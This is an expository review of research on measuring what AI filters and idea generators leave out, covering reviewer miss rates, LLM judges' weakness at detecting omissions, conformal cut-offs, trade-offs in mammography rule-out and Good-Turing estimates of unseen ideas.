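People probably miss rare targets partly because they demand more evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found strong evidence for this explanation, but no reliable change in people's ability to tell targets from other things. People may also stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing.

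Other researchers have blamed habit. After hundreds of "absent" answers, people may press the button before thinking about what they saw. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, note that letting people correct their answers helps in easy searches but not in difficult ones. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the misses mainly to wandering attention, based on an experiment with 60 people.

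The size of the effect in a real audit is uncertain. It was larger in experiments that told people after every answer whether they were right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms correct rejections, which may make people even readier to reject. Audit checkers rarely get such feedback, so they may miss less than the laboratory results suggest. On the other hand, most of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues pooled had a target in 2% to 5% of trials, and few went below 1%. They also had people search images, which may differ from reading documents.

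### Mixing in known targets

People miss targets more often when the targets are rare, and many obvious remedies have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which researchers showed people which parts of an image they hadn't looked at, displayed half of the objects at a time, or made people wait before answering. None of these removed the effect. Filming people improved their detection overall but didn't reduce the extra misses for rare targets.

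Adding more targets works better if they resemble the rare ones. Chen and Howe describe an experiment in which people found a rare tool more often when another tool appeared frequently. But a water bottle that appeared in 44% of trials did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1%.

Becker and colleagues mixed 50 images with known targets into 250 ordinary ones, a tenth of which had a target. After each planted image, they showed people where the target was. People then found more of the real targets, with almost no additional false alarms. In a second experiment, people looked for either a T or an O. When every planted target was the same letter, people found more real examples of that letter but no more of the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that people looked first at shapes similar to the targets planted most often but didn't inspect more of the image, which may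 explain this. An auditor who plants only modern documents might do nothing to help checkers notice the 40 older-vocabulary documents.

Chen and Howe tested whether planting used people's time better than double reading. In one arrangement, two people examined each image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person examined each image and spent the time saved on images with planted targets, raising the prevalence of targets from 4% to 44%. Planting seemed to increase both detections and false alarms, but there was no convincing evidence that it made people better at distinguishing images with targets from those without. Chen and Howe decided that these results didn't justify a clinical trial. An audit can tolerate more false alarms than a cancer clinic, because a second reader can dismiss a wrongly marked document in a minute or so.

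Planting still takes up reading time. Suppose a checker has time for 6,000 items and, like the radiologists, recognizes 88% of relevant items when half the pile is relevant but only 70% when almost none of it is. If the checker reads 3,000 dropped items and 3,000 planted ones, and finds nothing relevant among the dropped ones, the upper bound is 102 misses. If the checker instead reads 6,000 dropped items and finds nothing relevant, the bound is 64. Planting one item for every dropped item in the sample is worthwhile only if it more than doubles the checker's sensitivity. Planting fewer items is easier to justify, because the auditor needs some way to measure that sensitivity.

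### Adding a second checker

A second reader finds some of what the first one missed. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms. The first radiologist's referrals led to 616 cancer diagnoses, and a second radiologist, reading independently, found 82 more. The second reading also raised the number of women called back who turned out not to have cancer, from 2,312 to 2,842.

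In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, double reading raised average sensitivity from 63.9% to 68.6%, which cut missed cancers by 13%. If the two readers' misses were unrelated, they would find 87% of the cancers between them. Part of the shortfall probably comes from cancers that were invisible on the mammogram. *Errors in visual search* suggests another reason. In its experiments, people missed clearly visible targets almost at random, but were more likely to miss the same hard-to-see ones. A second checker can therefore catch the first one's lapses but may fail on the same difficult items.

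In the running example, two independent checkers, each with 50% sensitivity, would together recognize 75% of the relevant items, so the bound would fall from 180 misses to 120. If they always missed the same items, it would stay at 180. If the auditor counts an item as relevant only when both independent checkers mark it, their combined sensitivity is 25% and the bound rises to about 359, so following up every item that either of them marks is safer.

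High agreement between two checkers is weak evidence of their sensitivity, since two people who marked everything irrelevant would agree every time.

### When the checker knows the AI's decision

A checker who knows that an AI rejected every document in the pile has another reason to reject them. In Skitka's flight simulator and in the prescribing experiment, people missed more problems when an automated aid failed to raise an alarm than when they had no aid.

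In later simulator studies, which Skitka, Mosier and colleagues published in 2000, making people accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias. Training people about the bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss events that the automation didn't announce, so a second person doesn't guarantee an independent check when both rely on the same aid.

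A newer approach is to show people when an AI's answer is unreliable. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reports on a mammography tool that sorts the AI's predictions into reliable positives, reliable negatives and uncertain cases, which it leaves to the radiologist. Sensitivity was 61.7% without AI, 73.3% with standard AI and 93% or 95% with the new tool (the article gives both figures). Standard AI raised sensitivity, so the result isn't evidence that radiologists were deferring to its mistakes. The test also had far more cancers than ordinary screening does. About a third of the cases cleared without AI had cancer, so the results are weak evidence of how people would check a pool with one relevant item in 1,800.

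In an audit, it is simpler to hide the AI's decision and mix in items that the filter passed, as in a sound elusion test. Planting relevant items also helps disguise the pile of rejected items.

### Asking a language model what is missing

A language model can do some of the checking, but its accuracy depends on the question. It can judge a rejected document from the document itself, but the evidence that a summary or shortlist left something out is missing from the text under review.

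*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models by giving them a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, then asking which lines were missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2% on a score that penalizes both missed omissions and false alarms. No model scored above 40% on code. In a version with lines inserted instead of removed, the three models tested all scored at least 86%.

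Fu and colleagues suggest that the models' attention mechanism, which picks out relevant pieces of text, has nothing to pick out where text is missing. As evidence, they report that scores rose by an average of 35.7% when they put a marker in each gap. The models they tested are now old, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

A harder test from August 2026 found that the weakness remained. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied AI scribes, which draft a doctor's notes from a consultation. In three published audits of these tools, omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. Companies often use a second model, or judge, to check the notes against the transcript. To test such judges, the team made 500 pairs of notes, each with a correct note and a copy containing one error. The error was a missing fact in 298 of the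 copies and an added or altered fact in the other 202.

The team tried eight versions of the judge, varying the instructions, the form of the answer and the number of attempts. When a note had an added or altered fact, the judges gave it a lower score than the correct note 79% to 94% of the time, counting ties as half. For notes with omissions, they did so 50% to 63% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. In practice, a judge sees only one note. The best of the four versions that gave numerical scores flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the correct ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors checking AI-drafted messages caught only a quarter to a third of omissions, but they did about as poorly on other errors.

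Changing the judge's task helped more than rewording its instructions. In the new version, the judge first listed the facts in the transcript, then checked whether each one was in the note.

| Method | Notes with omissions flagged | Correct notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best scored judge with an open question | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate steps to list facts and check each one | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt to list and check, with extended reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% |

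The multi-step method flagged a note if any critical fact was absent. Averaging the answers would have hidden most of the omissions, because notes with an omission contained nearly as many of the listed facts (92.9%) as correct notes did (95.3%). When a fact was missing from one place but appeared elsewhere in the note, the single prompt caught only four of 57 omissions and the multi-step method caught none.

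The main judge was a GPT model that answered without extended reasoning. Allowing more reasoning improved its results on omissions, and a Gemini judge did better on single notes, but both were still much better at detecting added or altered facts than omitted ones. Models released since August may have narrowed the gap.

It is better to check an AI filter by giving a model each rejected paper and the inclusion criteria than by asking it whether a shortlist of ten papers is missing anything. The model then has text to judge, but it may still repeat the filter's mistakes, so the auditor also has to measure the model's sensitivity.

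### Measuring the checker and adjusting the bound

Suppose an auditor mixes 100 known relevant items into the 3,000 sampled ones, in random order and with no sign of the filter's decisions. The checker recognizes 80 of the 100 and finds nothing relevant among the sampled items. Dividing the original bound of 90 misses by 0.8 raises it to about 112, which gives a guaranteed recall of 89%.

That calculation treats 80% as the checker's exact sensitivity, but the estimate is uncertain because the test had only 100 items. If the auditor splits the 5% allowance for error equally between the two measurements, the checker's sensitivity could be as low as 71%, and the bound for a perfect checker would be 111 misses. The adjusted bound is 156 misses, and the guaranteed recall is 86%.

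The known items also have to be as hard to recognize as the real misses. Items that the filter passed are convenient to use but probably too easy to recognize, since whatever made the filter reject the real misses may lead people to reject them too. If the checker recognizes 80% of the known items but only 40% of the real misses, the simple calculation gives 112 misses when the correct figure is 225. Relevant items that earlier audits found in the excluded pool are a better choice, as long as the checker hasn't seen them before. Evans and colleagues suggest routinely planting cases to assess radiologists, although their experiment required fictitious names and patient histories, and safeguards to keep the cases out of official reports.

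No adjustment can correct for a kind of item that the checker never recognizes. If nobody has told the checker what the older vocabulary means, they may read all 40 documents that use it and mark every one irrelevant. Their sensitivity to that kind of document is then zero, so even reading the whole pool would not let us set an upper limit on the number it contains.

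## Choosing how much the AI may remove

Even with a good estimate of what a filter wrongly drops, somebody has to decide how much to let it drop. People sometimes make better decisions after an AI has removed some of their options, so letting it drop as little as possible may not be the best choice.

### Better decisions from fewer options

In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played a game about fighting a wildfire. Each game took place on a map of 100 tiles, some on fire. At each step, the player put out one burning tile, and the rest could spread the fire to their neighbors. The score was the number of healthy tiles left when the fire ended. An AI that had learned the game rated every burning tile, and the system faded out the low-rated ones so that players couldn't choose them.

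At the best setting, players did about 30% better than people without help and 2.3% better than the AI alone. The team measured results by how many tiles caught fire, so 30% better means roughly 30% fewer tiles lost. Most of the gain came from the AI, which by these figures lost about 28% fewer tiles alone than people without help. The team also seems to have picked the best setting and measured its benefit on the same games, which would exaggerate the small margin over the AI.

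The system rescales the AI's ratings so that the best tile gets 1 and the worst gets 0, then offers the player every tile rated within a fixed margin, ε, of the best. Suppose five burning tiles have rescaled ratings of 1, 0.96, 0.92, 0.6 and 0. If ε is 0.1, the player can choose among the first three. If ε is 0, only the top tile remains, so the AI in effect makes the choice. If ε is 1, the player can choose any of the five. The best results came with an ε of about 0.1.

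Designers have to find a good ε by having people play. To make this easier, the system adds a small random boost to every rating except the highest, so a slight change in ε changes the average result only slightly. Games played at one setting therefore provide information about nearby settings. The team's algorithm splits the range from 0 to 1 in half and tries the midpoint of each half. It discards any part that does much worse than the best, halves what is left, and repeats with more games. On the study's data, this got closer to the best ε than dividing the same number of games evenly among 100 values.

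This was a toy game, and unlike people who use a document filter, the players could still see the options they had lost.

An earlier experiment suggests that it can be better not to let people overrule the AI. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) asked 2,751 people which of 16 things, such as a bear or a bottle, appeared in a distorted photograph. An image classifier provided a *prediction set*, a list of the answers it rated as plausible. People had to choose from the list in the strict version, but could also select "Other" and give any answer in the lenient version. Unaided people were right 76% of the time and the classifier 85%. People were more accurate with the strict version in all the competitive settings.

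With the lenient version, people more often gave a wrong answer when the list contained the right one than gave the right answer when the list lacked it. This is only a partial explanation, because some of the wrong answers may also have been on the list, and the strict version wouldn't have prevented those. The classifier was also more accurate than the people, and being free to overrule it would presumably be more useful if it were less accurate.

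### When the right answer is gone

A system can raise average accuracy and still make some decisions worse. If a person must choose from the system's list and the list omits the right answer, they are certain to be wrong, even if they would have been right alone. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) defines *counterfactual harm* as the share of all cases in which a person would have been right alone but is wrong with the system.

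A person can judge a case for the first time only once, either with the list or without it, so estimating this harm requires an assumption. The stronger of the two the team considers, *counterfactual monotonicity*, is that anyone who would pick the right answer from a long list would also pick it from a shorter list that still contains it. Harm then occurs only when the person would have been right without the list and the list omits the right answer. Designers can count these cases from people's unaided answers before anyone uses the system, but no experiment can test the assumption.

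The weaker assumption, *interventional monotonicity*, is that people are on average at least as likely to be right with the shorter list. Experiments can test this, and the photograph data supported it except when the images were very easy. However, this assumption gives only a range for the harm. Suppose people judge 1,000 cases alone and get 760 right. The list omits the right answer in 20 of those 760 cases and includes it in 190 of the 240 they got wrong. Under the stronger assumption, the harm is 2%. Under the weaker one, it is between 2% and 21%, because some people who were right alone might choose wrongly from the list.

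Under the stronger assumption, Straitouri and colleagues found that every system that restricted people's choices caused some harm. On the more distorted photographs, the most accurate settings caused harm in more than 1% of cases, so a designer who set a 1% limit would have to give up some accuracy. On easier photographs, there was almost no trade-off. The measure treats all wrong answers as equally harmful, which is more suitable for identifying bears and bottles in photographs than for making medical diagnoses.

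### Misses that a person would have made anyway

Researchers who study breast screening have a similar measure. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* simulated rule-out on 114,229 old mammograms. It distinguishes the usual false omission rate, which it calls *gross*, from a *net* rate that counts only the women whose cancer the radiologist would have caught in ordinary screening. An earlier version of the study, *Triage with AI*, gives results for two cut-offs on the AI's risk score.

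| | Cut-off of 0.20 | Cut-off of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Scans ruled out | 75% | 36% |
| Cancers among them (gross) | 223, or 0.26% | 49, or 0.12% |
| Cancers radiologists would have caught (net) | 141, or 0.16% | 30, or 0.07% |
| Net figure if radiologists did better on the remaining scans | 121, or 0.14% | 0 |

Moving from the lower cut-off to the higher one would spare radiologists about 44,600 more scans but miss 111 more cancers that they would have caught, or about one for every 400 additional scans removed. The abstract gives the net rate at the higher cut-off as 0.017%, but 141 of about 85,700 scans is 0.16%.

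The last row assumes that radiologists with fewer scans to read would find an extra 30% of cancers in the remaining scans, which fits the figures if it means 30% of the cancers they currently miss there. The assumption is hypothetical. Radiologists in the MASAI trial did find more cancers with AI support, but the AI also marked suspicious areas for them, so the trial doesn't show that having fewer scans to read would be enough. Even if the assumption is right, the zero is a net figure. At the lower cut-off, 30 women whose cancers radiologists would have found would go home undiagnosed, while other women would benefit from the more careful reading.

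The same trade-off could occur in the running example. In the laboratory search task described earlier, people missed 30% of targets when 1% of images contained one, and 16% when 10% did. If document reviewers behaved the same way, they would find 700 of the 1,000 relevant items by reading all 100,000. The filter passes 950 relevant items, which make up about a tenth of everything it passes, so reviewers would find 84% of them, or 798. The filter would remove about 35 items that reviewers would otherwise have found, but they would still find 98 more in total than they would without it.

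Whether to count misses that a person would also have made depends on the decision. A clinic deciding whether to adopt a filter needs the net figure, which excludes them, because radiologists would have missed 82 of the 223 cancers anyway. But the net figure takes current human performance as the standard. A radiologist with a better tool might find some of those 82 cancers, though only if someone opens the scans. A filter can also score well just because it misses the same things people do. If reviewers never recognize documents in the older vocabulary, the net figure excludes all 40 of them.

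The net figure also goes out of date. Once radiologists stop reading the scans that the AI rules out, the clinic can update the figure only by having them read some of those scans. To decide whether the excluded scans are worth searching again, the clinic needs the gross figure, since a missed cancer is equally dangerous whether or not a radiologist would also have missed it.

### Setting a cut-off with a stated error rate

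*Conformal prediction* uses cases with known answers, called a calibration set, to choose a cut-off with a stated error rate. Suppose a developer has the filter's scores for 99 items known to be relevant and wants the filter to drop no more than 10% of relevant items. The developer sorts the scores and puts the cut-off at the tenth lowest. A new relevant item is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible places in the order, and ten of those places are below the cut-off, so the filter has a 10% chance of dropping it.

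The method works however the filter produces its scores. A poor filter gives many relevant items low scores, so the cut-off ends up low and the filter removes little. But the method requires the known items and the new ones to be *exchangeable*, as if someone had shuffled them together before dividing them. Drift after validation breaks this condition. So does calibrating only on relevant items that the filter has already passed, because none of them has a score below the old cut-off.

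The 10% is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. With 99 items, the filter's actual miss rate could easily be 7% or 13%. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez point out that developers can calculate how large a calibration set they need to keep the miss rate within a chosen margin with high probability.

If the calibration set has fewer than nine known relevant items, no cut-off can guarantee a miss rate of 10% or less, and the safe response is to drop nothing. With nine, the developer can set the cut-off at the lowest score, because a new relevant item has a one-in-10 chance of scoring lower. With eight, that chance would be one in nine, or 11%.

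The prediction sets in the photograph experiment come from the same method. For each calibration photograph, the developer records the score the classifier gave the right answer, then finds a threshold that about 90% of those scores reach. The prediction set for a new photograph includes every answer whose score reaches that threshold.

*Conformal risk control* extends this to other kinds of error, as long as making the filter less strict never increases the error. For errors that either happen or don't, the designer chooses the strictest cut-off that satisfies:

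(errors in the calibration set + 1) ÷ (calibration cases + 1) ≤ chosen limit

The added 1 in the numerator allows for the next case being an error. Straitouri and colleagues use this rule to limit counterfactual harm. With 500 calibration cases and a limit of 2%, the list can omit an answer the person got right alone in at most nine cases, because (9 + 1) ÷ (500 + 1) is just under 2%. In their tests, the rule usually kept harm within the limit, but it often rejected settings that would have been safe. These tests used only a tenth of the photographs for calibration, and larger calibration sets reduced the problem.

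### Why an average guarantee can fail the rare cases

In the example with 99 scores, every calibration item was relevant, so the guarantee applied to relevant items. Conformal triage systems often use *pooled* calibration instead, which sets one threshold from cases of every kind and limits only the average error across all of them. If the permitted error rate is a and the prevalence is p, the guarantee for true cases is much weaker:

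share of true cases whose set includes the right answer ≥ 1 − a ÷ p

Suppose 228 of 1,000 patients have a disease and the system is allowed to be wrong about 10% of them all. All 100 errors could fall among the 228, leaving only 128 of them, or 56%, with the right answer in their set. In the running example, where 1% of items are relevant, a 10% error rate would allow 10,000 errors, so the filter could miss all 1,000 relevant items and still meet the guarantee. To guarantee 95% recall this way, the developer would have to limit the overall error rate to 0.05%.

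*A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly this can turn out for patients with lung cancer. The team examined two models that predict whether a patient will die within two years, one from clinical information and one from features computed from scans. Both models were trained on one public collection of patients. The team then applied them to another collection with a lower death rate, in which 28 of the 123 patients with usable records (22.8%) died within two years.

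For each patient, the conformal rule produced a set containing "death", "survival", both or neither. A patient skipped review only if the set contained "survival" alone. Everyone else counted as sent to a doctor, including patients flagged as urgent, because they also take up a doctor's time. The audit used old records, so it didn't cause any patient to miss a review.

The team randomly divided the 123 patients into three groups and repeated this 200 times. Each time, it used 31 patients to correct the risk scores for the lower death rate, shifting all the scores in the same direction until their average matched the group's actual death rate. It used another 31 to set the threshold and the remaining 61 to test the result.

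| Rule | Clinical model: patients reviewed | Clinical model: deaths released | Scan model: patients reviewed | Scan model: deaths released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, uncorrected scores | 100% | 0% | 48% | 41% |
| Pooled, corrected scores | 43% | 39% | 48% | 41% |
| Separate thresholds | 96% | 2% | 98% | 2% |
| Label-shift method | 100% | 0% | 8% | 85% |

"Deaths released" is the share of patients who died within two years that the system would have released without review.

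With the clinical model, the correction led the system to release 39% of the patients who died, so only 61% of them had the right answer in their set, close to the theoretical minimum of 56%. In the worst 5% of the random divisions, it released at least 77% of the patients who died. Someone who monitored only workload and overall accuracy would have approved the change, because the share of patients who needed a review fell from 100% to 43% while the share of sets that contained the right answer barely changed, falling from 91.7% to 91.0%.

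The correction made almost no difference to the scan model. Li and colleagues conclude that such corrections don't always release more patients who die. The scan model's results also show that a pooled threshold can release many of these patients without a correction. The label-shift method did worse still, releasing 85% of the patients who died. It assumes that the two collections differ only in how common deaths are, which may not have been true.

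One remedy is to set separate thresholds, one using patients who died and the other using survivors, so that the 10% limit applies to each group. With the clinical model, this cut the share of deaths released to 2% by sending 96% of patients to review. The rule requires at least nine deaths in the calibration group to release anyone, but a group of 31 contained about seven on average. In about 77% of random divisions, the group contained eight or fewer, so the system couldn't release any patients.

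Li and colleagues attribute the heavy review mainly to this shortage of deaths, but the shortage can't fully explain it. When they used 61 patients for calibration, only 1% of divisions had too few deaths, yet the system still sent 85% of patients to review and released 7% of those who died. The clinical model probably also struggles to distinguish patients who died from those who survived. The exact percentages mean little for other hospitals, because every division reused the same 123 patients and the team had to exclude people whose records ended before two years. But the weakness of the pooled guarantee follows from the arithmetic and doesn't depend on them.

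The audit also shows how many labels a developer needs. At a death rate of 22.8%, a random group of 55 patients has at least a 90% chance of including nine or more deaths. If only 1% of items are relevant, as in the running example, reviewers would have to judge about 1,300 random items to have the same chance of finding nine or more relevant ones.

### Protecting what a person already chose

Separate thresholds can also protect people's own judgment. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025), a person lists the plausible answers, then an AI removes some and adds others. The designer limits how often the AI may remove the right answer if the person listed it (say, at most 5% of the time) and sets how often the AI must add it if the person didn't (say, at least 70%). The paper proves that the shortest lists satisfying both limits come from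 using one threshold for answers the person listed and another for the rest. In tests on images, medical questions and numerical predictions, limits could be chosen so that the combined lists were shorter than the person's or the AI's, contained the right answer more often, or both.

People may change their lists as they learn what the AI does well. A doctor might list fewer diagnoses for patients with whom the AI is reliable, and the original calibration would then no longer apply. Noorani and colleagues therefore offer a version that adjusts the thresholds after every case. With a 5% limit, the relevant threshold loosens 19 times as much when the AI removes a correct answer as it tightens when the AI keeps one. These adjustments balance when wrongful removals happen 5% of the time.

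These adjustments depend on learning the right answer after every case, so somebody would have to keep checking a sample of the items an AI filter drops. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) points out that when a person and an AI have repeated exchanges about a single case, nobody can calibrate the thresholds in advance, because the AI's suggestions influence what the person proposes next.

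### The price of a miss

Conformal methods can keep a filter within a chosen miss rate, but someone still has to choose that rate by weighing the harm of a miss against the burden of a review. An item is worth reviewing if its chance of being relevant, multiplied by the harm of missing it, exceeds the burden of reviewing it.

Fan, Thompson and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices*, explain why accuracy figures alone are not enough to decide how much the AI may remove. When researchers simulate rule-out on scans that radiologists have already read, removing scans can only reduce the number of cancers found and the number of healthy women called back. In one American study in which AI ruled out 19% of scans, sensitivity fell from 90.6% to 90.1%, while specificity rose from 93.5% to 94.2%. To judge whether that is an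 improvement, someone has to decide how many avoided false alarms would justify one missed cancer.

For the United States, Fan and colleagues treat finding one cancer as worth the same as sparing 162 healthy women a callback. The figure comes from how American radiologists behave, on the assumption that they already strike the best balance. The table applies it to results from Norway, where researchers simulated three levels of rule-out, and converts their percentages into numbers per 100,000 screenings.

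| Scans ruled out | Cancers found | Healthy women called back | Net loss, measured in callbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 610 | 2,590 | 0 |
| 30% | 600 | 2,000 | 1,030 |
| 50% | 580 | 1,520 | 3,790 |
| 70% | 530 | 670 | 11,040 |

Ruling out 30% of scans, for example, loses 10 cancers, which are worth 1,620 callbacks, and spares 590 healthy women a callback. The net loss is equivalent to 1,030 callbacks. By this measure, ruling out any share of scans is worse than ruling out none, but the measure leaves out the reading time saved, which is the main reason to use the AI.

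Suppose a clinic gives reading 20 scans the same weight as calling back one healthy woman. Ruling out 30% of scans saves 30,000 readings, equivalent to 1,500 callbacks, for a net gain of 470. Ruling out 50% or 70% still produces a loss, so 30% is the best of the levels in the table. Now suppose the AI and the patients are the same, but radiologists are so scarce that the clinic gives reading five scans the same weight as one callback. The net gains at 30%, 50% and 70% are then 4,970, 6,210 and 2,960, so 50% is best.

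This calculation is only an illustration. Fan and colleagues consider the American figure unsuitable for Europe, where two radiologists usually read each scan and call back fewer women. They estimated a separate value for Europe and still found no significant improvement from rule-out. The detection rates are also rounded, so the 10 cancers lost at the 30% level could be close to zero or about 20.

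The formula used to choose a cut-off can build in a trade-off between missed cancers and reading time without anyone noticing. *Triage with AI* calls its higher cut-off, which rules out 75% of scans, mathematically optimal. The formula behind it, Youden's J, gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as a percentage point of specificity. If one woman in 150 has cancer, this makes missing a cancer only as bad as having radiologists read about 149 healthy scans. In the calculation above, missing a cancer was as bad as reading 810 scans when radiologists were scarce and 3,240 when they weren't. The clinic saves the reading time while the patient suffers the missed cancer, so neither the clinic nor the software's vendor should set this trade-off alone.

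## Options never generated and research never tried

All the methods so far for counting misses start from a list of what the filter removed. In the wildfire game, for example, every hidden tile was on the map, so researchers could check whether hiding it helped the players. But when someone asks an AI for ten research ideas or a report on the literature, nobody has a list of the ideas it didn't propose or the papers it didn't find, so an auditor can't sample the excluded items or release some of them. The auditor can still use repetition in the AI's output to estimate how much more it could produce, or compare the output with a list made independently.

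### The Good-Turing estimate

Alan Turing worked out how to estimate what a sample has missed while he was breaking the German Enigma code, and I. J. Good published the method in 1953. *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025) recounts that Turing had a simple justification for it, but Good later forgot the details. The formula is:

chance that the next item is new ≈ number of items seen exactly once ÷ number of draws

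One way to see why it works is to imagine making one more draw and then shuffling all the draws. Whichever draw ends up last is new only if its item appears nowhere else. Since the order is random, the chance of this is the share of draws whose item appears exactly once.

Suppose a hospital manager asks a model 500 times, in separate conversations, for one way to shorten waiting times. After merging ideas that differ only in wording, the manager has 120 distinct ideas, 30 of which came up only once. The chance that the next answer is new is about 30 ÷ 500, or 6%, so another 100 requests would probably produce at most about six new ideas.

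The same figure also gives a rough estimate of the total number of ideas. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) divides the number of distinct answers by one minus the share of answers seen only once, which here gives 120 ÷ 0.94, or about 128 ideas. The true total is higher if many of the unseen ideas are very rare. If all 500 answers are different, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate.

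*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a limit on how far off the 6% estimate could be. With 95% confidence, the error is at most 23 percentage points with 500 draws and at most 5 points with 10,000. These are worst-case limits, and in the simulations in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025), this type of estimate followed the true value closely.

The manager can also get a wrong estimate by miscounting the ideas or collecting them badly. Counting paraphrases as separate ideas might raise the number seen once from 30 to 150, and the estimate from 6% to 30%. If the manager asked for all 500 ideas in one conversation and told the model not to repeat itself, nearly every idea would appear only once, and the formula would give almost 100% even if the model was about to run out of ideas.

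### Estimating how many theorems a model can name

In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) applied a refined version of the estimate to nine language models, all now old. They asked each model 30,000 times for 20 mathematical theorems, checked the answers against Wikipedia and two mathematics databases, and merged different names for the same theorem. They then estimated how many theorems each model would name if it gave 100 times as many answers.

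GPT-4o named 702 theorems, fewer than the 868 named by the older GPT-3.5. But the estimated total it could name was higher, at 1,189 against 1,064, because more of its theorems had come up only rarely. Ranking models by what they have produced so far can therefore give a different order from ranking them by an estimate of what they could produce.

Some of the estimated totals contradict each other. For a Mistral model, Li and colleagues estimate 1,723 diseases that affect particular parts of the body, but only 1,276 diseases of all kinds. For DeepSeek-V3, they estimate 241 theorems but only 203 mathematical results of all kinds, including theorems. The Good-Turing estimate is fairly reliable for predicting the next draw, but these figures suggest that an estimate for 100 times as many draws can be badly wrong.

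### Ideas that more sampling never reaches

Even a perfect estimate would apply only to this model with this prompt. If the model always assumes that patients have to come to the hospital, it will never suggest phone appointments. As the manager keeps asking, the chance of a new idea falls toward zero, but phone appointments are still missing. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026), a mathematical study of AI systems that generate ideas, check them and retrain on the results, similarly describes Good-Turing as a measure of diversity within one batch of output, not of the valid ideas still undiscovered. To reach ideas outside the model's range, the system needs something else, such as human guidance or deliberately broader exploration.

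Retraining can narrow the range of ideas a system produces in practice. If each round makes an idea the system has already accepted 65% more likely relative to one it hasn't found, that advantage grows about 148-fold after ten rounds. Avestimehr and colleagues show that pulling each new version back toward the original model limits this growth, to at most about 2.7-fold if the pull is as strong as the reinforcement. Their equations describe a simplified system, not the training of a real neural network, but they show how a feedback loop can suppress ideas that the original model could have produced.

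Separate conversations with the same model also tend to start with similar ideas. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that first ideas varied more between people than between runs of a model. The gap roughly doubled with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. After the first idea, people and the original model moved into new categories at the same rate, about one per idea. A single conversation can therefore look as varied as one person's brainstorming, even though ten conversations overlap much more than ten people's brainstorming would. Asking the model to answer as various ordinary people spread the ideas out more than asking it to answer as various creative people.

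### Comparing the output with an independent list

To check whether the model misses ideas like phone appointments, the manager can ask the hospital's staff to write down their own ideas before they see the model's. If they list 40 and the model produced 28 of them, its recall against that list is 70%, and the manager can read the other 12. Capture-recapture then gives an estimated total of 120 × 40 ÷ 28, or about 171 ideas, of which the two lists contain 132. The true total is probably higher, because the staff and the model are both likely to think of the obvious ideas.

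A checklist works the same way for AI search reports and summaries. It helped the AI judges that compared doctors' notes with transcripts, but a literature report has no single transcript to check against, so somebody has to decide which papers and findings it should contain. They should decide before reading the report, because readers of a well-written report can easily come to believe that whatever it includes is what matters.

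*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used future research as the reference list. The team froze the literature in four areas of computer science at the end of 2025 and had AI agents search it and write more than 90,000 research proposals. They compared the proposals with 11,566 papers that researchers in those areas published between January and August 2026. The team built its collections of papers by choosing about 20 landmark papers in each area and following the citations from there. An auditor of a search report could build a reference list in a similar way.

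The agents cited quite different sources from the researchers. To compare two reference lists, the team divided the number of papers on both by the number on either. In machine learning systems, the team compared each 2026 paper with its closest match among the others and found an average overlap of 21%. The agents' overlap with the 2026 papers was between 2.5% and 4.9%. Across all four areas, it averaged about a quarter of the human level. The low overlap doesn't prove that the agents missed important papers, because researchers' own reference lists are incomplete and partly a matter of habit. Narrow reading doesn't explain it either, since some groups of agents cited a wider variety of sources than the researchers did.

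The proposals had even less in common with the papers. A language model compared the problem, motivation, approach and other parts of each idea, and the agents' proposals matched the 2026 papers only 18% as well as those papers matched one another. The proposals shared problems with the papers more often than solutions. For example, one paper dealt with AI models made of many sub-networks, which slow down when they have to keep loading new ones. Its solution was to retrain the model to reuse sub-networks that were already loaded. For the same problem, an AI agent proposed leaving the model unchanged and trying to predict which sub-networks it would need next.

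The variety of an AI's output is a poor guide to what it leaves out. In one area, a group of agents produced 3,441 combinations of tasks and methods, more than the 2,871 in the human papers, but covered only about half of the human combinations, with common ones given more weight. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compared ideas from nine model settings with 11,683 human research ideas and found that every model's mix was far from the human one.

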